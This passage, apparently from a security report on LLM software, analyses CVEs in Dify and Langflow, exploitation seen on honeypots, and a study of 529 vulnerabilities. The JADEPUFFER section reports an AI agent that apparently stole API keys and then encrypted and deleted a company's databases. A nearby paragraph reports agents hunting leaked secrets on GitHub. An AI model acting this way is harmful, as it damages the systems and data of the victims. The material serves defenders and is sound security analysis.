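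With low harm to confidentiality and none to anything else, the impact part of the formula is 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41. The exploitability part is 3.89, the same as for the multi-machine vLLM flaw that scored 7.5, so the total is 5.3, or "medium". Adding low harm to integrity, since the deletion route can make the daemon act, raises the total to 6.5. Attackers may find something in the daemon that two researchers missed, and custom plugins and later versions may expose more. These possibilities are a good reason to fix the flaw quickly, but using them to defend the 9.4 would mean scoring a possible future flaw.

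Other parts of the record also fit poorly with the finders' account. The description mentions authenticated users, but the score is for an attack that needs no account. CISA's 18 May assessment rates the technical impact as "total". NVD's *CVE-2026-41948 Detail* repeats VulnCheck's 9.3 and adds no score of its own.

The preview flaw, which exposes real documents, scores much lower. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41949* rates it 5.9 under CVSS 3.1, and OSV's *CVE-2026-41949* (2026) rates it 8.2 under CVSS 4.0, both with high complexity. An operator who patched strictly by CVSS 3.1 score would deal with access to performance data well before access to documents. The tracing flaw should have ranked first, because it gives an attacker whole conversations and requires only an identifier that the app itself provides, but its score of 9.1 is also slightly below that of the path traversal.

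### Two releases and a hotfix

Zafran first reported a flaw on 14 December 2025. The fixes came out in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 May | The last of the four CVE records becomes public |
| 19 May | Version 1.14.2 adds tenant checks to tracing and document preview |
| 4 June | Enterprise version 3.9.5 comes out with an incomplete fix for the path traversal |
| 9 June | Date of the hotfix for 3.9.5 |
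| 22 June | Zafran publishes its article |
| 25 June | Version 1.15.0 fixes the path traversal in the free edition |

Shani and Zaban call version 1.14.2 partially patched, and its release notes list no fix for the plugin daemon. Operators of the free edition could easily have stopped upgrading there. The MITRE record lists versions up to 1.14.1 as affected, so a scanner would report 1.14.2 as safe, and SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* also reported that 1.14.2 contained the patches. Shani and Zaban recommended that anyone still using 1.14.2 block traversal attempts with a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the server.

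Dify responded in a post on X on 25 June, which traeai's *Important Security Update* (2026) reproduces. It told users to upgrade to 1.14.2, which had most of the fixes, and said the rest were ready for the next release. Dify also warned that some of the information in circulation didn't reflect the current state of the fixes. The warning was fair because the press report was wrong, although the error was in Dify's favour.

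Paying customers got the complete fix about two weeks before everyone else. In the enterprise release notes, *v3.9.5* (2026), Dify admits that the first attempt "did not fully address" the flaw. The flaw became public on 30 March, according to the MITRE record, and users of the free edition then waited almost three months for a fix.

### Why Dify keeps fetching the wrong addresses

Dify's users expect it to download files from links, read web pages and call other companies' services. Nobody can list all the permitted addresses in advance, which makes server-side request forgery (SSRF) hard to rule out. Most websites seldom need to fetch an address that a visitor supplies, so they can forbid such requests or allow only a short list of addresses.

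Dify therefore has a proxy, a separate program that should handle such requests from the API service and refuse those to internal addresses. It protects only the requests sent through it. Developers have to remember to call Dify's proxy function, but Python's ordinary web libraries are just as easy to call and work well in tests.

Two reports describe requests that bypass the proxy in Dify's tool import. A console user can add a tool for a model to call by giving Dify a schema, a machine-readable description of the service's functions. In INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6617* (2026), the user gives a link to the schema, and the API service fetches it without the proxy. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6618* (2026) covers a less obvious case, in which the user pastes the description in as text. According to VulDB's *LangGenius Dify &lt;= v1.13.3 Server-Side Request Forgery (CWE-918)*, one of the accepted formats contains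 a link to the full schema, and the parser follows it, again without the proxy.

Both flaws require an account, and both are "blind", meaning the attacker doesn't directly see the internal server's response. Response times and error messages can still reveal which internal services are running. A plain request can also trigger an action on a service that trusts all traffic from inside the network. INCIBE lists both at 6.3 under one version of CVSS and 2.1 under another.

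Dify had made the same mistake earlier when reading Word documents, which can refer to content stored elsewhere. GCVE's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in langgenius/dify* (2025) describes how Dify requested such content while reading an uploaded document, using an ordinary web library instead of the proxy. Version 0.11.0 fixed that. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12775* (2025) describes an SSRF in the function for testing a new tool. File upload by link had an SSRF in version 1.0 and later a second, described in OSV's *CVE-2025-56520* (2025), which affects versions up to 1.6.0 and has a severity score of 5.3. Six of the 26 earlier CVEs listed in vuln.today's *Dify* involve SSRF.

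According to INCIBE's entries for the two 2026 flaws, Dify did not respond to the person who reported them. In July, about three months after the entries appeared, Dify fixed the schema import in its enterprise edition and acknowledged that users could have reached cloud credentials and the internal databases. INCIBE's range of affected versions for CVE-2026-6617 is also wrong. It ends at 0.6.9, but the enterprise line that Dify fixed is built on version 1.13 of the free edition. A scanner using that range would have missed nearly every installation in use.

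Dify changed the proxy's default settings that same month, according to *Release v3.9.12*, a page that also holds the notes for earlier enterprise releases. The proxy now blocks loopback and private addresses, and the addresses where cloud machines get their credentials, before it allows any other requests. It previously relied partly on rules that came with Squid, the proxy program, so even requests correctly sent through the proxy may not have been safe.

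Even the new settings include a way to permit private addresses, because many companies install Dify so that its workflows can use their internal systems. For these companies, a request to an internal address may be an attack or an intended use, and the proxy can't distinguish the two by address alone.

### What the code sandbox contains

Dify lets its users run code, so it can't treat their code as a sign of an attack. It runs the code in a sandbox, away from the API service and its secrets. The sandbox uses chroot, a Linux feature that makes one folder look to a program like the entire file system. According to a reply on Dify's forum, code on the public cloud can't connect to databases or websites by default.

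INCIBE's *CVE-2025-3466* (2025) describes a sandbox flaw in Dify versions 1.1.0 to 1.1.2. A user's code could replace standard JavaScript functions before the sandbox applied its restrictions, then run as root and reach secret keys and internal servers. The restrictions may otherwise have been sound, but they were applied too late, as was LMDeploy's type check. Version 1.1.3 fixed the flaw.

An older flaw, CVE-2024-10252, let attackers use SSRF to run code as root in the sandbox. The sandbox receives code in requests from the API service, so an attacker who could make a Dify server send internal requests could submit their own code. Armis describes the damage as a takeover of the sandbox, including possible deletion of the whole service, but doesn't describe any damage to the API service or the database.

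CVE-2026-18632 is a flaw in how Dify renders templates. Dify's workflows can fill in text using Jinja, the template language through which a malicious model file could take over SGLang. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18632* (2026) reports that Dify up to version 1.14.2 did not neutralise dangerous elements in these templates, and that an exploit is public. An attacker needs an account to use it. Dify did not respond to the vulnerability report.

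The faulty file belongs to Dify's code executor, the part of the API service that prepares code for the sandbox, so the template probably runs inside the sandbox. If it does, an attacker who breaks out of the template can do roughly what the same console user could already do by adding a code step to a workflow. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18632* (2026) gives the flaw a moderate severity score of 5.3, which is consistent with that. The flaw would be much more serious in an installation where the template ran in the API service, or where the sandbox had a flaw like the one in JavaScript.

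The sandbox isolates only the code that Dify sends to it. All four of Zafran's findings are in the API service, which determines what Dify fetches and whose data it returns, so even a perfect sandbox would not have prevented any of them. The sandbox also does not prevent SSRF in the API service.

### Keys and scripts in the browser

Before version 1.11.0, Dify's API service sent model providers' API keys to users' browsers in plain text. GCVE's *Dify Vulnerable to Plaintext API Key Exposure via Model Provider Configuration Endpoint* (2026) explains that non-administrators could read a key and use it elsewhere. A company that had connected its OpenAI account, for example, would pay for that use.

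Masking a key with dots on a web page doesn't protect it, because anyone can open the browser's developer tools and see what the server sent. The server failed to check whether users were entitled to see the key before sending it. Ideally, it wouldn't send the key to anyone, since a browser doesn't need it to use the model. Tenable's *CVE-2025-67732* (2026) lists scores of 6.5 and 8.4 under the two versions of CVSS. Upgrading stops the leak but doesn't cancel keys that someone has already copied, so operators also have to replace them.

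Seven of the 26 Dify flaws in vuln.today's list let an attacker place a script in a page that another user opens. With CVE-2025-3467, an attacker could send a message containing a script to a published chatbot, and the script could steal an administrator's login token when the administrator read the chat log in Firefox. CVE-2026-26023, fixed in version 1.13.0, was in the code that draws charts in a chat. The script could also come from the model's output, so anyone who could influence that output, such as the author of a document the model searches, might have been able to attack the person reading the answer.

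Some of the reported flaws have nothing to do with AI. In version 0.10.1, the password-reset function didn't verify the reset code, so a stranger could take over any account, including an administrator's. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-63387* (2025) describes a function that returns system settings without a login, but Dify's maintainers rejected this report. They said the behavior was deliberate, because the console can't load without the settings, and that the settings include no secrets. If they are right about the data, this isn't a vulnerability.

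### A PDF reader eighteen months out of date

Dify's document preview extracts text from PDFs, Word files, web pages and other formats. For PDFs it uses pypdfium2, a Python package that contains a copy of PDFium, the PDF reader in Google's Chrome browser. A use-after-free bug in PDFium became public as CVE-2024-5846 on 11 June 2024. Dify kept using a version with the bug until 21 December 2025.

Unlike the other Dify flaws described here, this is a memory-safety bug. It came from a compiled library bundled inside a Python one, which is also how vLLM got its video decoder. Shani and Zaban write that an attacker would only have had to upload a malicious PDF and preview it to gain access. That goes further than their evidence, because they describe no working attack, and a use-after-free may only crash the program. The bug is still in a bad place, because the preview function belongs to the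 API service, and an attacker who got code to run there would be next to Dify's master secret and every tenant's data. Shani and Zaban recommend parsing uploaded files in a sandbox, and Dify already has a sandbox for code.

Dify now updates its dependencies often, at least in the enterprise edition. Dify's *Release v3.13.4* collects the notes for autumn 2026, when almost every release replaced outdated libraries. Scanner results in these notes vary greatly, with 24 critical findings for version 3.13.1 and none for 3.13.2. Customers who need certain integrations, such as the ChromaDB vector database, have to use an alternative API service that Dify labels "insecure". A November scan of this service found 16 critical and 54 high-severity problems.

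A clean container scan covers only the libraries, not Dify's own code. Shani and Zaban explain that scanners recognise the packages inside a container, but Dify's code is copied in directly, and its CVEs refer to "Dify" while the containers have names such as "dify-api". Zafran has an interest in stressing this problem because it sells a product for it, but Dify's own notes support the claim. The scan of enterprise version 3.9.5 on 4 June found no critical or high-severity flaws in any container. The hotfix for a path traversal that its finders rated 9.4 is dated five days later.

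## Langflow: public endpoints that run submitted code

Dify sends users' code to a separate sandbox, but Langflow, another open-source application platform, normally runs it inside the server program, where the company's API keys are. Most of the flaws described so far have no recorded attacks, but attackers have persistently targeted Langflow. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) lists 12 Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited by August 2026. Before 2026, there was evidence of exploitation for only one.

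### Components are programs

A Langflow user builds a workflow by placing boxes on a canvas and connecting them. One box might receive a question, another search a set of documents, and a third send the results to a model. Each box is a component, a short Python program whose source code Langflow stores with the workflow. Users can edit this code or write new components.

When the server builds a workflow, it passes the submitted code to `exec`, a Python function that runs text as a program. The code can therefore run before anyone uses the finished workflow.

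Langflow is designed to run code that arrives over the network, whereas a llama.cpp server runs a stranger's code only if it malfunctions. An attack on Langflow may therefore differ from ordinary use only in who sent the code. Screening the code for suspicious actions wouldn't help much, because legitimate components also open files, read keys and contact other servers. Security depends on restricting who can submit code, so every function that accepts code has to check that the sender is authorized.

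Langflow's auto-login, which is on by default, undermines that check. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), a copy of advisory GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx, explains that auto-login gives an administrator's token to anyone who requests one. A login requirement therefore gives almost no protection on a server that strangers can reach with this setting on.

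### CVE-2025-3248: the code checker

When someone writes a component, Langflow's editor sends the code to the server, which checks it for errors. The check ran some of the code and required no login, so anyone who could reach the server could run Python on it. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) lists versions before 1.3.0 as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8.

Attackers soon used the flaw. Cybersecurity Help's *Critical Langflow bug exploited to deploy Flodrix botnet malware* reports that, according to the security company Trend Micro, attackers searched for exposed Langflow servers and installed Flodrix, which adds a machine to a network of hijacked computers. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 5 May 2025 and gave US agencies until 26 May to deal with it.

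Langflow's developers fixed the flaw by requiring a login to use the code checker. This was workable because people who write components normally have accounts. But the fix protected only that function, and another function that accepted code could not require a login.

### CVE-2026-33017: a public workflow that the caller could replace

Langflow users can share a workflow with people who have no account. Anyone with the link can run it through a feature called the Shareable Playground (Corgea, *Langflow*).

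The function behind the link takes the identifier of a public workflow and was supposed to run the copy in Langflow's database. But it also accepted workflow data as an optional parameter. If the caller supplied this data, the server built that workflow instead and ran whatever Python it contained. The parameter was probably left over from the version of the function for logged-in users, who might want to test changes before saving them.

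An attacker needed the identifier of a public workflow on the server, which appears in the workflow's shared link. If auto-login was on, the attacker could create a public workflow instead of finding one. The attacker's code ran with all the permissions of the server program and could read its files, keys and database.

Requiring a login would have shut out the visitors for whom the playground exists. Since the developers couldn't restrict who called the function, they had to restrict what it ran. The advisory therefore recommends removing the parameter:

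```
Before
    workflow = the caller's version, if there is one;
               otherwise the stored version
    build the workflow, running its code

After
    workflow = the stored version
    build the workflow, running its code
```

A visitor can still type a question into a public workflow but can no longer supply its code. The server loads the code from the database instead, so it doesn't have to check whether a visitor's code is safe. Saving a workflow to the database requires an account. Auto-login would still defeat this protection, because an outsider could use the administrator's token it grants to save a malicious workflow and then run it.

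The same mistake appears under a second number, CVE-2026-48519, with a score of 9.6. Corgea's entry describes code in the same parameter of the same function, so the second CVE may be a duplicate.

Another public feature had a similar problem, CVE-2026-19286. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that IBM, which owns Langflow, disclosed it on 24 August. The flaw is in the function that lets agents in other systems call a Langflow agent. The function doesn't properly enforce its restrictions, so an outsider may be able to run code if the operator has enabled the function and published a workflow that needs no login.

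### Version 1.8.2 did not contain the fix

Langflow 1.9.0 is the first official release that fixes CVE-2026-33017. The release notes for 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as patched, but the maintainers' advisory named 1.9.0, which didn't exist yet.

Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) of JFrog, in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix among the changes in 1.8.2. They then ran a public exploit against that version's Python package and official container, and it worked on both. The maintainers confirmed that the fix is in 1.9.0. GitHub changed its database entry on 26 March, and the advisory now lists 1.8.2 as the last affected version.

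NVD corrected only part of its entry. GCVE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) includes NVD's data. The description there covers versions before 1.9.0, but the product list for automated matching still covers only versions before 1.8.2. A scanner that uses this list would report 1.8.2 as safe.

CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 25 March and gave agencies until 8 April to address it. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates version 1.9.0, the first official release that fixed the flaw, to 14 April, six days after the deadline. Until then, agencies could install a nightly build (an automatic test version), which had stopped the exploit in JFrog's test, or they could block access to Langflow or switch it off.

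### What Sysdig's decoys recorded

The security company Sysdig set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers leave open to attack, within hours of the advisory. They ran vulnerable copies of Langflow with several cloud providers and in several regions. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March, 20:05 | GitHub's database publishes the advisory | |
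| 18 March, 16:04 | First attempt to exploit the flaw | 20 hours |
| 18 March, 16:39 | Sustained scanning of several decoys begins | 20½ hours |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker starts copying environment variables | 25 hours |

Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses in the first 48 hours. Four of them appeared within 35 minutes of each other and sent the same code, which ran a harmless command and reported the result to an outside server, as scanners do to confirm that a machine is vulnerable. The requests carried the name of nuclei, a common scanning tool, but nuclei's official collection had no test for this flaw yet, so somebody had probably written one privately.

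The other two addresses used custom scripts and went further. One listed the server's folders, read its list of user accounts and tried to download a second program. The other copied the environment variables, searched for databases and settings files, and read the passwords and keys in them. In a real installation, those passwords and keys would have given the attacker access to the company's databases and cloud accounts.

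The six addresses may belong to only two groups. Sysdig thinks one operator probably ran the four scanning addresses. The two that stole data sent it to the same server, so they may also have shared an operator. Sysdig doesn't give the number of decoys, and decoys can't show how many real servers the same people attacked. The company also sells software for detecting such attacks, so it benefits from the message that patching is too slow, though this is no reason to doubt the timestamps.

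The 20-hour figure depends on which publication date is used. GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) shows that the Langflow project published the advisory on 16 March, so anyone watching the project could have seen it a day before it entered GitHub's wider database. The first recorded attempt came roughly 40 to 64 hours after the project published it.

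Sysdig also stresses that no exploit code was public at the time, meaning that no separate GitHub repository contained any. However, the advisory's current text includes a complete working demonstration. If the original version did too, attackers only had to adapt it, and their speed would be weaker evidence of skill than Sysdig suggests.

### Some flaws waited months for an attacker

Sysdig presents its result as part of a trend, citing the Zero Day Clock project's finding that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. Organisations take about 20 days to install a patch. The drop is probably real but exaggerated, because the median can include only flaws that attackers have already exploited. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, the 2024 median does not yet include flaws that attackers first exploit in 2027, whereas the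 2018 median has had time to include flaws that were exploited just as slowly.

Langflow's own record varies widely:

| Flaw | Became public | First report of attacks | Added to the KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 16 March 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
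| CVE-2026-0768 | 9 January 2026 | 29 August 2026 | Not listed on 1 September 2026 |

The early dates for the two 2025 flaws are when VulnCheck added them to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities. CVE-2025-34291 lets an outsider run code because Langflow doesn't properly check which website a request comes from. CISA added it to the KEV catalog almost four months after VulnCheck listed it, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's alert, *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), followed on 29 May. An operator who waited for the KEV listing before acting would have been exposed to known attacks for those months.

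Even the first reports of exploitation can be late. In January 2026 the security company Tenable told Langflow's maintainers about CVE-2026-5027, a path traversal flaw in file uploads, which The Stack says was fixed in version 1.9.0. According to Reiter and colleagues, an attacker used the flaw to gain control of a VulnCheck decoy on 20 May. VulnCheck investigated the decoy and listed the flaw as exploited on 8 June, 19 days later. The listing could easily have taken longer if the attack had been on an ordinary company's server, where nobody expects one.

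### CVE-2026-0768: the code checker again

In July 2025, three months after the developers added a login to the code checker, a researcher reported that outsiders could still run code through it. The report went through the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a Trend Micro programme that buys reports of flaws and passes them to developers. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports that ZDI made the flaw public in January 2026 without a fix.

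GCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) lists version 1.4.2 as affected and reports that the attacker's code runs as root. The version looks odd, since 1.3.0 was supposed to require a login for the same function. Auto-login may explain this. If anyone can get a token from a server in its default state, ZDI could reasonably count the attack as needing no login. In that case, the 2025 fix worked as written but left default installations open.

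The attacks began on 29 August. SecurityWeek reported that by the following Monday VulnCheck had seen more than 360 attempts against decoys in the United Kingdom, mostly from Russian addresses. The attackers looked for environment variables, secret keys and SSH access (remote logins to a server).

It is less clear which version fixes this flaw. OffSeq's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, an automated entry from late November, lists 1.4.3 as the fix, but that may just be the next number after the last affected version. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* reports that Langflow tightened the validation of component code on 1 September, in versions 1.11.6 and 1.12.0, but had not confirmed that this closed the flaw. Version 1.12.0 also has an optional sandbox for components that run code. The safest course is to run 1.12.0 or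 later with the sandbox on, and still keep untrusted users from reaching the server.

Langflow has also become easier to attack. Ferris (2026) reports in *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* that Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made exploits, added six for Langflow in October, including five for critical code-execution flaws. Security teams use the toolkit to test their own servers, but attackers can also use it to exploit flaws they don't understand.

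### What attackers look for on these servers

Reiter and colleagues followed two attackers on VulnCheck's decoys. One installed a program that collects passwords and keys, and software for controlling the machine remotely. The other got in through CVE-2025-3248 on 22 April 2026, began mining cryptocurrency on 29 May, switched off the server's audit log in June and then used the machine to search for more targets. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a gateway for model requests, that also aimed to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

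An attacker who steals keys from a Langflow server can gain access to other systems, whereas mining uses only the victim's hardware. The server needs keys for every model provider, database and cloud service that its workflows call, and many operators supply them as environment variables, which any code in the server process can read. Until the owner cancels a stolen provider key, the thief can use it from any computer to run models at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. The owner may not notice before the bill arrives.

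Some attackers want the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. CVE-2026-33497, a path traversal in the function that serves profile pictures, lets an outsider read this key. CrowdSec saw requests matching the attack from 275 addresses between 19 and 31 August. Someone with the key can presumably forge a login, and a logged-in user can run code, so this file-reading flaw can lead to code execution.

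In total, VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three of the flaws. The count is high mostly because automated scanners can hit the same decoy repeatedly. VulnCheck could see only hundreds of real Langflow servers on the internet that were still vulnerable.

### Campaigns and their victims

Decoys record what attackers try but provide little evidence of who has been harmed. The most detailed account of a victim is in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a Sysdig report on an operation that used CVE-2025-3248. The attack software collected keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers from a Langflow server, copied Langflow's database and scanned the internal network. It then attacked a separate company's production database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases. It never saved the encryption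 key, so the company could not have recovered the entries by paying the ransom.

Clark concludes that an AI agent ran the whole operation, partly because it diagnosed and corrected a failed login in 31 seconds.

The Langflow server was probably a decoy, since Clark mentions text that someone had planted on it, and the attacker was able to return to it after the report came out. The database server seems to have been real, but Clark doesn't name its owner, and Sysdig doesn't know where the attacker got the administrator password for it. The operation therefore shows that an attacker can use a Langflow server as a base, but not that the database password came from one. Brandefense (2026) points out that the whole account rests on one company's research.

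The attacker returned in July with new software designed to encrypt about 180 file types, including GGUF and other model formats. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, estimates that retraining a lost company model would cost $75,000 to $500,000. This is a reason to back up models, but the article identifies no company that lost one.

VPNCentral's *MuddyWater-style campaign scanned 12,000 systems before hitting Middle East critical sectors* describes another campaign, in which attackers stole files using methods similar to those of MuddyWater, an Iranian state-linked group. It lists a Langflow flaw among at least five that the attackers used, but doesn't connect any victim to that flaw.

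Attackers were still exploiting the old code-checker flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in November 2026, 19 months after Langflow fixed it. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for leaked application secrets and used them to enter organisations. Posts collected by Intruder report that an address from this campaign was also used to attack a VulnCheck decoy through the Langflow flaw, in search of AI provider keys.

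## What the cases share, where they differ and how typical they are

Of the eight cases so far, only Langflow has a record of real attacks.

| Case | What the attacker controls | Access needed | Missing check | Demonstrated effect | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp's RPC server | Tensor descriptions | Its network port; no login | Whether an address lies inside a buffer | Commands run as root on a test server | None known |
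| Model files in llama.cpp and Ollama | Sizes and counts in a GGUF file | llama.cpp: a user loads the file. Ollama: the server's port | Whether sizes overflow or exceed the data | llama.cpp: crash. Ollama: theft of chats and keys | None known |
| llama-server's idle unloading | Timing and content of a request | The server's port, with unloading on | Whether the model is still in memory | A read from an address the attacker influenced | None known |
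| vLLM's media and embeddings | A video or a tensor | The server's port, with a video model or embeddings on | Whether data fits the memory reserved for it | Code execution, according to the advisory | None known |
| Code in models and cluster messages | Python code or pickled objects | An operator loads a model, or an open internal port | Whether the user allowed the code; who sent the message | Code execution | None known |
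| Shared caches and scheduling | Text and timing of valid requests | Ordinary use of a shared engine | Whose cached text a request may match | Prompts recovered, answers changed, server stalled | None known |
| Dify | Identifiers, file names, web addresses | Mostly a free account | Whether the caller's tenant owns the item | Other tenants' chats and documents read | None known |
| Langflow | A workflow's Python code | The server's port | Whether the caller may supply code | Code execution | Many, several in the KEV catalog |

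Langflow is also the easiest target in the table. Its attackers send ordinary Python, while the llama-server race worked about once in 100 attempts and produced only a misdirected read. Someone who wants API keys has little reason to try the race. But the last column also depends on which attacks are detected and reported. Security companies run Langflow decoys and publish what they record, whereas an attack on a GPU machine inside a company's network might never become public. "None known" is therefore weaker evidence that no attacks have happened for the RPC server than for a program that is usually exposed to the internet.

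### Mistakes that recur

In five of the eight cases, developers fixed a flaw and a nearly identical one later received its own CVE. Usually the first fix covered the function named in the report, but the same data could still reach the dangerous operation by another route. The 2024 patches to the RPC server did not cover the command that runs a graph. vLLM needed three fixes to stop a model's own code from running against the operator's wishes. In vLLM's handling of sparse tensors, the last flaw was in an earlier fix.

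These examples don't show how often fixes fail, because a complete fix produces no second CVE and researchers look hardest at code where somebody has just found a flaw.

Trust in the internal network is just as common. The RPC server, vLLM's workers, the ZeroMQ sockets and LMCache all accepted messages without checking who had sent them, and Dify's plugin daemon left that check to the API service. The developers assumed that outsiders couldn't reach the internal network, but attackers can reach it through the application platforms, for example through Dify's SSRF flaws or a hijacked Langflow server like the one in the JADEPUFFER operation. A company that puts Langflow on the same network as its GPU cluster is partly relying on Langflow's login to protect the cluster.

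Other flaws became reachable through convenience features. Langflow's auto-login logs the user in without a password, Ollama's push function sends a model to the address in its name, and vLLM's compatibility path for SageMaker works without the API key. The first two are sensible on a laptop with one user, and the third may be harmless behind Amazon's access controls. They become dangerous when someone moves the program to a shared server without changing anything else.

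Many of the riskiest features are off by default, including the RPC server, idle unloading and, since version 0.11.1, vLLM's prompt embeddings. This protects most installations, but not those whose operators need the features, and CVSS base scores don't account for it. Documentation sometimes leads people to the riskier setting, as with SGLang's option for client code and LMCache's Kubernetes example. Two important exceptions are Langflow's auto-login and vLLM's shared prefix cache, which are on by default.

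### Three groups with uncertain borders

The flaws also differ in how much they depend on language models. Dify's missing ownership check on document previews is an ordinary bug that any website storing customers' files could have. The overflows in the GGUF parser are ordinary too, but attackers can reach them only because people load model files from strangers. The timing leak in the prefix cache seems to exist only because of how engines serve models.

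Other cases are harder to classify. The idle-unloading race is a use-after-free, a very old kind of bug, but it is in a feature that exists because an unused model can take up tens of gigabytes. A game server that unloads empty maps could have the same race, so the bug probably belongs with the GGUF overflows. Dify's tracing flaw is a missing tenant check, like the preview flaw, but it is in a feature that exists to record prompts and answers. Langflow's public endpoint could have appeared in any automation tool that runs users' scripts. Two careful people could easily differ on how many flaws are "ordinary" and how many are "made reachable by an LLM feature", depending on how broadly they define an LLM feature.

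The third group is less distinct than it looks, because shared caches leaked information through timing long before language models existed. For example, a website could infer which other sites a visitor had opened by measuring how quickly the browser loaded images from those sites.

A better way to separate the cases is by how much honest users lose when a flaw is repaired. They lose almost nothing to a bounds check or an ownership check. But Sun and Xiao proved that closing the prefix cache's timing leak completely means giving up some of the benefit of sharing. By this test, the SGLang crash and the overflow that mixed up users' results are ordinary bugs, even though both occur in code that handles many requests together. The third group then contains only the timing leak and perhaps the altered answers, if rounding turns out to be their cause.

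However, the test isn't specific to models. Blocking internal addresses in Dify also hinders honest users, and that conflict is unrelated to how a model runs.

### The study of 529 vulnerabilities

The eight cases were chosen because they are instructive, so they may not be typical. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger sample in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They searched GitHub for LLM software with more than 1,000 stars, recent updates and more than 30 reported issues, and kept 567 projects. They then gathered 4,157 records from public databases, security companies and huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, unrelated entries and anything from before ChatGPT's release, they read 597 reports by hand and kept 529, which affected 77 projects.

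Two researchers labelled the reports independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two researchers' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.65 on the first tenth of the reports. After they clarified their definitions, it was 0.91 on another tenth.

| Type of software | Projects | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps and front ends | 21 | 210 | 39.7% |
| Logging and operations tools | 11 | 124 | 23.4% |
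| Training frameworks | 9 | 67 | 12.7% |
| Agent frameworks | 12 | 41 | 7.8% |
| Retrieval, vector databases and data pipelines | 9 | 38 | 7.2% |
| Model serving and inference | 10 | 28 | 5.3% |
| Gateways | 1 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Quantization | 1 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Plugins and tool calling | 3 | 4 | 0.8% |

By this measure, the eight cases are unrepresentative as a group. Six concern engines and the software around them, which account for about one in 20 flaws in the sample. The other two, Dify and Langflow, are much more typical.

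The causes differ in the same way. Wang and colleagues class 431 flaws (81.5%) as traditional. The largest groups are path traversal (121), injection, in which a program mistakes input for code or commands (91), and faulty access control (76). Memory-safety bugs feature in four of the eight cases but are rare in the sample. The 32 flaws from faulty calculations and unhandled conditions, plus six from memory corruption in model parsers, make up 7% of it, and some of those are divisions by zero or null pointers that only crash a program.

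The other 98 flaws (18.5%) are classed as "LLM-specific", but the boundary of this category is also unclear. It includes 54 flaws in handling model files, prompt templates and datasets, of which 28 involve unsafe deserialization of a model. In another 24, a program trusts the model's output, for example by running it as code. The remaining 20 are in operations tools (16) and distributed training (4). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws in operations tools "stem from traditional attack vectors". One of these let a user of the monitoring platform Lunary edit another organisation's prompts, the same mistake as Dify's. The LLM-specific share falls to 15.5% if those 16 count as traditional, and to 4.5% if it includes only the flaws that depend on a model's output.

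None of the study's categories covers faults that let one request affect another through a cache or a batch. These faults may be rare, but they are also hard to find, and academics who demonstrate one don't always apply for a CVE number.

A sample of reported flaws mainly shows where people have looked. Of the 529 reports, 348 (66%) came from huntr, whose contributors have good reason to prefer flaws they can find quickly. Finding a path traversal in a web app takes one odd file name, while finding the llama-server race takes a debugger and a lot of time. Serving frameworks average 2.3 reported flaws each, compared with 10 for front ends, which could be because their code is safer, because it gets less scrutiny, or both. Similarly, the 490 projects with no recorded flaw may be safe, or nobody may have checked them.

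Counting flaws also gives a harmless crash the same weight as a stolen database. The researchers recorded whether similar flaws had recurred and mention patch effectiveness as one of their questions, but the paper reports no results on it. The paper therefore doesn't show whether incomplete fixes are as common as the eight cases suggest.

### Why counts of exposed servers disagree

Published counts of exposed AI servers range from 25,000 to more than 350,000. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports one of the latest, by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 endpoints. Only 2% of them, about 740, had HTTP authentication. The lowest figure is in the headline of AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU*, a much weaker source.

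| Source | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Search-engine entries for 15 programs | 320,102, including 155,423 for Ollama |
| Wang and colleagues | Not given | Search-engine entries for 21 projects | 353,211, of which 63,243 responded |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Ollama servers | About 300,000 |
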